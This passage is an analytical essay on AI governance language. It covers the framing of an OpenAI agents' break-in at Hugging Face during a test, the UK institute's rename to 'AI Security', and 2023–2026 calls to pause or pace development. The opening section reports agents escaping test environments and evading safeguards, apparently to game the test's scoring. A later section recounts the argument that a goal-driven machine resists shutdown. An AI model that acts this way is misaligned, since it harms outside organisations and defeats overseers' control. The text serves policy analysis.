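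OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), their report focused on how the agents worked together. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. This is close to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task.

Other observers focused on the people in charge. IANS, a security advisory firm, pointed to gaps in monitoring and governance in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that models were breaking out of test environments. In STAMP's terms, the sensors had produced information that the controller had not used. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its own models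 had breached three organisations, and the Anadolu Agency reported that this happened during misconfigured evaluations.

| Name | Where it locates the fault | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Security breach | Weak barriers and software flaws | Stronger isolation; repairs; help from cybersecurity agencies |
| Misconfigured test | The set-up of one evaluation | Checks before each test |
| Incident response failure | Staff and procedures | Better monitoring; clear authority to stop a test |
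| Reward hacking or misalignment | Training and scoring | Different rewards; alignment research; limits on training runs |
| Loss of control or "rogue AI" | The relation between people and the system | Independent testing; means of shutdown; possibly a pause |

The names are compatible, since one event can involve a badly built test, an inattentive company and a badly trained model. Someone who uses only one name will probably consider only the remedy associated with it.

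Whether the attack was a loss of control in the official sense depends on the text.

| Definition | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| 2026 report | Probably not, because people regained control without extreme cost |
| EU Code | Arguably, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents |
| SB 53 | Apparently not, because it caused no known death or injury |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, because the agents broke their operators' rules and exceeded the intended scope |
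| Apollo Research | A Deviation, unless the damage exceeded about $1.4 billion |
| STAMP | Yes, because the controls failed to keep the agents isolated |

In September, Senator Hawley opened an investigation into what he called "AI models going rogue" (Business Standard, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He also called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected this behaviour, so he blamed the company as well as the models (CNA, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*). He cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The passages that the news agencies quoted do not use the term "loss of control", which his own bill had defined a year earlier.

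The senators' requests were more modest than their language. Hawley, whose subcommittee oversees disaster management, demanded documents and answers to 16 questions. Blumenthal wrote separately about reports that the agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards. Senator Chris Van Hollen treated the attack as a matter for the federal cybersecurity agencies and wanted them to get information about OpenAI's models. Only Senator Bernie Sanders, who said the technology was escaping the companies' control, proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing other advanced work. OpenAI asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Apart from Sanders's bill, these requests would be almost as appropriate after a serious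 security breach as after a loss of control.

### Does the term assume intent?

Sceptics object that "going rogue" implies a choice to disobey, which software does not make. Bareis and colleagues had already complained that papers on existential risk habitually describe AI as a person. The evidence from the Hugging Face case gives the objection some support. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, its models acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On the sceptics' view, OpenAI gave a powerful tool a badly specified task, and talk of rogue machines draws attention away from the people who set it.

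The 2025 report defines the relevant capabilities by behaviour and outputs alone, so the definitions do not require intent. An investigator can check whether an agent disabled a monitor without deciding whether it meant to. The report states that even a word like "scheming" does not presuppose human-like thought. In the 2026 edition, "oversight evasion" replaces "scheming" in the table of capabilities.

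The classic argument for the risk doesn't assume malice, so the absence of malice is also less reassuring than it sounds. The 2025 report repeats a researcher's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off, since "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". If the agents broke into another company only to do well in a test, they illustrate this argument better than a hostile machine would.

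Official language sometimes refers to a system's goals as well as its behaviour. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill describes a system that "pursues goals" other than the intended ones, although the 2025 report acknowledges that researchers cannot directly observe a model's goals. Gruetzemacher's categories also rely on something like intent. He separates accidental loss of control, for which he recommends automatic cut-offs, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system deliberately undermines human control and governments must escalate their response step by step. The July attack fits neither category well, because the agents got round the barriers in their way but apparently did not aim to escape control. People choosing a response can observe whether a system adapts when they try to stop it, so this may be a more useful test than whether it intends harm.

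## From "AI safety" to "AI security"

When the British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the institute's planned tests covered loss of control, help for malicious users, the strength of safeguards, and harm to society, including bias. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias.

### What "AI safety" came to cover

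Engineers who certify aircraft or chemical plants usually define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that people who discuss AI have stretched this definition. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that concepts of harm tend to widen in two directions. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. The term later spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague, and vertically to milder ones, such as a single aggressive act between equals.

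"AI safety" has expanded to cover new kinds of harm, including existential risk and systemic injustice, such as a hiring program that disadvantages one race or sex. It has also expanded to cover less severe harm to emotional wellbeing. Older standards counted severe psychological injury such as trauma, whereas some researchers now want safety tests to cover chatbots that leave users anxious or dependent. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike a car's brakes, can adapt to a lonely person's weaknesses.

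Whether the concept of AI safety has crept beyond its original meaning depends on the starting point. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that some researchers have defined the field by catastrophe for as long as the phrase "AI safety" has existed, so for them bias was the later addition. By contrast, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) show in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that British parliamentary committees and ministers concentrated on bias, privacy and transparency from 2016, and that the 2021 AI strategy left catastrophic risks to a section at the end. Fearnley and Habli have a clear baseline in engineering standards, but the people who met at Bletchley in 2023 had learned the word "safety" in at least three different settings.

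Governments also associate "safety" with different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appear near "safety" in official texts more often than chance would predict. "Safety" was most strongly associated with "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. The US texts include President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the US result may be out of date.

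Fearnley and Habli think the expansion encourages assessors to look at how different harms interact and makes developers state which harms a safety case addresses, but they do not say whether it is good or bad overall. It can also give the field too much to cover. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American workplace safety agency to deal with discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries.

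Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad meaning of "AI safety", which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think a definition should explain why the field's main projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. A definition limited to catastrophe marginalizes research on bias and privacy. One that treats AI safety as a branch of engineering excludes philosophical work on why machines might seek power, as well as proposals to license developers. These exclusions matter because a field's boundaries influence whom governments consult. The broad definition still leaves out some questions, such as whether a state may legitimately let an algorithm decide a case at all.

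Their argument is more convincing for a field of research than for a public agency, which can't grow just because more people take up the subject and so has to choose which harms to test for. The AI Safety Institute reported in its first year that it had recruited 23 technical researchers and hoped to have a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. A team of that size could not test every model for every harm that the broad definition includes.

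### Did breadth make the term easier to replace?

A broad term lets a government drop part of its meaning without appearing to abandon the rest. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) included both safety and security in the institute's remit. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's press release of 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised that the institute's work "won't change", but the same release excluded bias and freedom of speech. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both men could cite the 2023 remit in support.

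American evidence suggests that association with other terms also hurt "AI safety". Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* reports that the US standards agency told scientists who worked with the American institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from a list of expected skills. Officials who disliked work on fairness apparently saw safety as part of the same programme. They would have had less reason to do so if "AI safety" had referred only to weapons and AI systems escaping human control.

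In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said that the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute. The British government did not give the vagueness of "safety" as its reason. The politics had also changed. Days before the renaming, US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to McKay's *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks*. A narrower term such as "catastrophe prevention" might have been just as unwelcome to governments that wanted to promote AI. The British government probably changed the name for political reasons and found the change easier to present because "safety" was a broad term.

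"Security" also has more than one meaning. Rachovitsa defines AI security as protecting models and infrastructure from outside attack, such as a thief copying a model, and computer engineers often use the term this way. The British government mostly uses it to mean protecting people from attackers who use AI, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help.

### The institutes' remits before and after

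The table compares the British institute's 2023 priorities with the February 2025 announcements and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which describes two years of testing.

| Subject | November 2023 | February 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Priority | Priority | Tests of cyber skills and of help with biology and chemistry |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | New team, working with the Home Office | Not named |
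| Safeguards | Priority | Not named as a focus | Tested and strengthened with companies |
| Loss of control | Priority | Absent from the press release; in Kyle's letter as risks from "the models themselves" | Tests of autonomous behaviour; funding for research on loss of control |
| Manipulation | Priority, as a harm to society | Not named | Tests of "human influence" |
| Bias and discrimination | Priority | Excluded | Not named |
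| Privacy | Priority | Not named | Not named |

Most of the technical work continued. Bias is the only 2023 priority that the government expressly dropped, since freedom of speech had not been on the list. Rachovitsa concludes that the institute now deals only with security risks, but the factsheet includes research on loss of control, which contradicts this unless "security" also covers AI systems that misbehave without an attacker's involvement. Her stronger point is that the institute's public materials replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", which shifts attention from the effects of AI companies' products on society to society's responsibility to withstand them.

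Democracy remained a concern after the change. In 2023 the institute planned to study how ordinary use of AI might affect democracy and trust in institutions. In 2025 Kyle spoke of protecting democratic values from people who would use AI against them. In Entman's terms, the value at risk stayed much the same, but the blame shifted from the technology and its makers to attackers.

Observers have read the new remit in opposite ways. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the mandate as broader than before, covering both safety and security, although the 2023 remit already covered both and the 2025 remit excluded bias. The AI Security Institute now gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without using the word "safety" or "security".

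In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's purpose had been to advance "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini). The center now concentrates on what officials call demonstrable risks, which Rachovitsa takes to mean security risks. She objects that this treats psychological and social harms as hypothetical even though researchers have documented them. The government narrowed the work toward security, although the center's new name does not include the word.

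According to Rachovitsa, the two governments also proposed renaming the international network of AI safety institutes, but the proposal failed. The United States did not join the network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped lead them. The director of South Korea's institute said of the new policies that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

### Safety, Action and Impact

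The international summits also dropped "safety" from their name, but their agenda widened. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* limited the 2023 meeting at Bletchley to misuse and loss of control, and left other harms to bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. The first summit therefore had a narrower scope than the institute that Britain launched at the same time.

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. It ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which Britain and the United States refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 under the themes of people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI".

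The institutes kept studying dangerous capabilities but dropped much of their work on AI's effects on society. The summits took up jobs, inclusion and the environment, and treated danger as one topic among several. The term "AI safety" had covered all these subjects, at least loosely, and no single term replaced it.

### Securitisation, step by step

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in 1998. They treat security as a status that people give to an issue, in four steps:

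1. A speaker with standing, such as a minister or general, describes the issue as a matter of security.
2. The speaker claims that it threatens the survival of something valued, such as a state or a people.
3. An audience whose agreement matters accepts the claim.
4. The audience then tolerates exceptional measures, such as secrecy or the suspension of normal procedures.

Suppose a minister tells parliament that a foreign state is about to use AI to shut down the power grid. If parliament agrees and lets ministers seize data centres without a court order, the minister has securitised AI. If parliament instead demands evidence and sends the matter to the energy regulator, the attempt has failed at the third step. The theory explains how people come to accept such claims and leaves open whether they are true.

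Kyle's announcement completed only part of the sequence. He had standing, and he announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign policy officials. He named weapons, cyberattacks and crime as threats to citizens and allies. But he also rejected "the doomsayers" and promised growth in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Crimes such as fraud don't endanger a nation's survival, and he did not ask anyone to accept exceptional measures.

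A milder form of securitisation may describe his case better. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes speakers who describe a threat from those who describe a risk. A threat comes from an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional defence, while a risk arises from conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precaution, monitoring and regulation.

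They coded 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, 10.7 per cent of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.3 per cent regulation. In Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.6 and 20.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that an institution's structure and mandate influence the language it uses. This fits Swidler's tool kit theory, although a national security commission was unlikely to write mostly about regulation in any case. They also found more threat language under Trump's first administration than under Biden's, but considered the evidence inconclusive.

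Scientists more often describe AI as a danger to humanity than to one nation, a pattern that theorists call macrosecuritisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the 2023 extinction statement as an example and read it as threat-based because it mentions extinction and nuclear war. That reading is debatable, since the statement doesn't name an enemy or call for exceptional measures.

National and global security can support each other. If a state protects its citizens by requiring its AI companies to stop their systems from helping with biological weapons, people elsewhere become safer too. The two conflict when governments treat AI as a means of defeating a rival. In an extreme case, a state might bomb a rival's data centres because it expects the rival to be first to build a system that gives a decisive advantage. The effect depends more on which danger a government fears and how it responds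 than on whether it speaks of the nation or of humanity.

### A security label and a security measure

A government can call an issue a matter of security and still deal with it by ordinary means. Biden's order cited national security and required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and the aviation industry routinely follow comparable rules, which nobody regards as emergency powers. Renaming the British institute compelled developers to do even less. The institute is not a regulator, and neither the press release nor Kyle's letter announced any power to block a model.

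Conversely, officials may take exceptional control of a technology without giving a speech about it. To tell whether AI has become a security matter, one therefore has to look at who can now forbid something, under what authority, and who can appeal. AI would probably have to be securitised before a government could control every system above some level of capability through a compulsory register. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence. That would have been an exceptional measure, but the commission could only recommend it.

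### Mythos and access to the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, explains that Mythos can find several flaws in a piece of software and combine them into a working attack, a job that previously required a few highly skilled people. The same skill helps software companies find and repair flaws in their own software.

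Ball, a former White House adviser, reports that the US government asked Anthropic not to extend access beyond that group, but did not object when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. He also writes that senior officials had played down catastrophic risks until then. After Mythos, David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, accepted that companies could not release such models to everyone as soon as they were ready. Mythos's demonstrated capability had changed more minds in Washington than renaming an institute had, as one would expect from Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

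The request over Mythos is closer to a security measure than the British renaming is. Officials influenced the release of a commercial product through a private request instead of a published rule that a court could review. But Anthropic had already chosen to restrict the model, so the government was asking it to continue its own policy.

Similar arrangements followed. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, written in summer 2026, the administration accepted the release of Fable 5, a less dangerous model, after several rounds of negotiation with Anthropic. The company had to demonstrate its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so that the model can refuse them. Leicht adds that this solution cannot work for models that anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safeguards. He also says officials were considering whether to limit such models, restrict the strongest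 systems to trusted partners, and move control of AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. The administration had also just declined to publish its planned framework for access.

Leicht writes that the companies cooperated though no law required it, partly because they feared what the government might otherwise do and partly because their own products alarmed them. He admits that officials often partly reversed these moves. He predicts further securitisation, so he has a reason to see a pattern in scattered events. Informal requests also leave few public documents to check his account against.

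In Britain the links to intelligence are easier to document. The institute works with the defence ministry's scientists and with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Its interim director in early 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The UK government moved the institute from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to its July 2026 fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The move is weak evidence of securitisation, because the government's stated reasons were economic growth and the use of AI in public services.

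### Money, authority and cross-party support

Supporters of the security frame expect it to bring resources and authority that "safety" could not. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who prefer risk management to talk of enemies, accept part of this argument. They think a state can use its own security apparatus more easily than it can start multilateral negotiations, and that national action can lead to negotiations later. For example, states ended biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security and only later negotiated the treaty banning these weapons.

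The changed remits give the claim limited support. The renaming documents announced a new team and closer work with security bodies, but no budget increase or new legal authority for the institute. Kyle's letter described the work with defence scientists as continuing, so some of the partnerships were not new. They are still valuable because, as the 2023 remit explained, judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon requires secret knowledge, so only governments can run certain tests.

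It is harder to credit the new name with cross-party support. A Conservative government founded the British institute, which survived Labour's victory in July 2024 while still called the Safety Institute. The American institute is a better example for supporters of the new name. President Trump revoked much of his predecessor's AI policy but kept the institute, and his administration dropped "safety" from its name about five months after he took office.

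### Rights, state power and faults in the systems

The critics are right that bias lost its place in the institute's work. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes one who welcomed action against criminal misuse but feared that harms the government had promised to tackle would go unaddressed. Kyle answered that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social solutions to discrimination. That work is useful, but it does not replace an institute with early access to the newest models. In July 2026 the government announced that it would distribute the department's functions among other ministries. The fact sheet reassigns online safety and misinformation but does not mention bias.

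Ball argues that if fear of Mythos gives officials control over who may use it, they could slow the repairs that would make everyone safer. Software companies want to fix the flaws in their products, but governments sometimes keep flaws secret so that their spies can use them. Ball says this makes governments the only legitimate organisations with a reason to leave software insecure. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) raises a related concern about defence partnerships, that AI systems with flaws of their own could create new weaknesses in the security services that adopt them. Leicht considers more state control inevitable and wants to divide it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

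The last objection is that the security frame suits threats from enemies better than faults in AI systems themselves. The British remit partly addresses this, because the institute still tests for autonomous behaviour and the government funds research on loss of control. Kyle's letter also described unsupervised models as a future security risk. But every example in his press release had a human culprit, and the American measures mostly concern who may use a model. Such limits can help stop criminals from misusing Mythos, but they would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were still inside OpenAI's own test and no outsider had access to them.

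## "Superintelligence" and the calls to pause or pace development

Governments that treat AI as a security matter have mostly limited who may use the strongest models. Since 2023, campaigners have asked companies to stop or slow the development of stronger ones. By autumn 2026, the heads of several leading companies had said they agreed. The US government had also adopted "Super Intelligence", the campaigners' name for the technology they most fear, as its official name for all AI, but it rejected a slowdown.

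### Four requests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on every AI laboratory to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium, according to the letter. Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed early, and the number of signatures later passed 30,000. No leading company stopped training, and in July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act shared some of the letter's concerns, but asked for a summit of world leaders.

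The institute's statement of October 2025 called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The statement set no deadline and named no model. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. They included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 extinction statement but did not sign this one. A month later, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams, Trump launched a national AI research programme with an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

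The third request came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The letter, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 names. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

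Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked his own industry to slow down. In June he had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly to keep up with AI. The news agency ANI summarised his plan as three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would give independent auditors permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Altman agreed within an hour and promised to match that commitment. Musk also agreed, writing "Dario is right".

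| Text | Subject | Action requested | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Stop training them for at least six months | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refuse |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Prohibit its development until two conditions are met | Not named |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated AI development | Develop the means to slow it | The US government, with other countries |
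| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The most capable models | Admit outside evaluators and coordinate on a slower pace | AI companies, then governments |

### From "pause" to "pace"

News reports often treated "pace" as a synonym for "slow down". The television station 6abc published a CNN report on its website under the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported more precisely that the employees wanted help building tools for slowing development "if it ever becomes necessary". A researcher who thought the present speed was right could sign the July letter but could not honestly have signed the 2023 letter.

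The request changed along with the word. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop immediately, whereas the employees asked for the ability to slow down later. In terms of Entman's functions, the problem stayed much the same but the remedy became weaker. Amodei's essay restored part of the original remedy, since he wanted the industry to actually slow down, though he didn't ask it to stop.

The employees and their companies had a practical reason to prefer this version. In February, Anthropic had cited competition when it dropped its own commitment to pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, that a laboratory that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a joint race at 1. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 4 and its rival gets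 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3.

Now suppose that inspectors can detect a company that races, and that a government imposes a penalty of 2 on it. A company that races alone then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by slowing down with its rival. If both race, each gets −1, so either would do better by slowing down and getting 0. Each company now does better by slowing down, whatever its rival does. On this reasoning, the July letter asked for the inspectors and the penalty, because without them a company that pauses risks getting 0.

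The example assumes that everyone prefers a joint slowdown to a race. A company that expects to win may prefer to race, and so may a government that sees AI as a contest between nations. According to the article in Common Dreams, Trump told a reporter "Whoever wins AI wins" the day after Amodei's essay was published.

"Pace" can also include "pause". Someone who wanted a full halt could support the July letter as a first step, because the methods for checking that a foreign laboratory has slowed its training would mostly work for checking that it has stopped. "Pace" probably also appeals more to competitive companies, since it suggests staying in the race, while "pause" suggests giving up ground. This appeal is an inference, as none of the published accounts explains why the drafters chose the word.

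The theory of frame alignment suggests that softer wording makes a demand easier to accept. The call to "pace" development did win support from chief executives and chief scientists who had not signed the 2025 statement, but it did not persuade the White House. On 14 September Trump said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president with a high IQ, and he spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vice President Vance called companies' requests for government regulation a Trojan horse.

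### The companies' goal and the campaigners' fear

Two groups used the word "superintelligence" before Trump did. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and warned that people might be unable to control it. AI companies used the word for their goal. Altman has called OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else", and in 2025 Meta named its main AI division Superintelligence Labs.

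The campaigners and the companies used "superintelligence" to mean roughly the same thing, a future technology far beyond human ability, but disagreed about whether anyone should build it. The word was useful to the campaigners because, when they called for a ban, they were asking governments to forbid what the companies said they were trying to do, and the companies could not easily dismiss it as a fantasy.

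### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". It covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes or older documents. According to the order, today's systems far exceed what the field's founders imagined when they named it seventy years ago, and the new term better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text.

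For now, the federal definition of "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises this as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That includes spam filters and programs that recommend films, and hundreds of millions of people already use such systems every day. This is far from the campaigners' meaning, which is a kind of system that does not exist yet and that they do not want built.

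The order also reverses the moral judgement attached to "superintelligence", which the campaigners used for a danger and the White House uses as praise. This resembles the rhetorical redescription that Skinner studied. Trump has defended the change as "ACCURACY in language", though on Skinner's later view no neutral authority could confirm such a claim.

Hindustan Times reports that the order aimed to improve the image of a technology that many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 per cent preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a data centre in their community. The newspaper's later article, *‘Accuracy in language’*, says that Trump first suggested the term to allay concerns that industry leaders had raised about AI's dangers. If so, he adopted the word partly in response to people who were using it as a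 warning.

The administration's policy did not change when its vocabulary did. It had already refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" in a June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which still used the old name. By the two measures in the first section, the outcome is redefinition, and the word reached quite a high level. It has a legal definition, and an operative provision requires agencies to use it, but that duty covers what they call AI and has no effect on how anyone develops it.

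Some adopted the term quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that it was updating its communications. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. This is close to Hajer's structuration, though only within the White House. An opinion piece in Dossier used "SI" throughout, printing OpenAI's name as "OpenSI", while attacking the "SI doomers" and their "loaded" words, such as "alignment" and "risk". One reader commented that nobody could use the new term and expect to be serious about AI.

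The term has spread slowly outside the government, and Trump has pressed harder. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 27 October he asked when The Wall Street Journal would change its usage. In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. The commission could question companies' filings informally, but a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost analysis. Companies could also challenge the rule in court as compelled speech.

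The definition may also change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition that reflects the capabilities praised in the order. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not require the White House to publish the proposal and that only Congress can enact it. A narrower definition could bring the official meaning closer to the campaigners' and remove ordinary software from laws that now apply to "artificial intelligence".

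### What the White House accord contains

On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
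2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The clause on hacking covers the kind of accident that had happened at Hugging Face, and "alignment" is the specialists' term. Amodei and Musk had both supported a slower pace 17 days earlier, but the text they signed does not mention slowing down.

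| Demand | Source | Nearest equivalent in the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or slow the development of stronger models | 2023 letter; Amodei's essay | None |
| Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe | 2025 statement | None |
| Obtain strong public support first | 2025 statement | Controls that are supposed to give the public "confidence" |
| Develop international tools for pacing | "Pacing the Frontier" | Regular meetings of the companies to update standards |
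| Give outside evaluators the same access as employees | Amodei's essay | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no stated level of access |

The accord thus takes up the first of Amodei's three steps in a weaker form and leaves out the other two. The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so it could approve a company that is training a model no controls could contain, as long as the company's own controls all work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing.

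*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the accord as a change of direction since June, when the president set up a voluntary system for officials to examine the strongest models before release. Under the accord, the companies and outside auditors do the checking, which Trump called "self-policing".

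The promises may still have legal effects. Arnold & Porter note that regulators or private parties could sue for deceptive practices if a company breaks a public commitment, and that a listed company could face action for misleading investors. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four layers as the ordinary standard of care, even for companies that never signed. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps". If Congress did so, it would enact the industry's version of oversight but not the slowdown.

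### The dialogue with China and the Super Intelligence Force

The term was used in diplomacy shortly before it was used in the civil service. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, although Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the new term. The next exchange was due by November.

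A dialogue between the two leading AI powers could in principle become the international effort that the July letter requested, but the administration's other statements make this unlikely for now. Two days before the announcement, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation.

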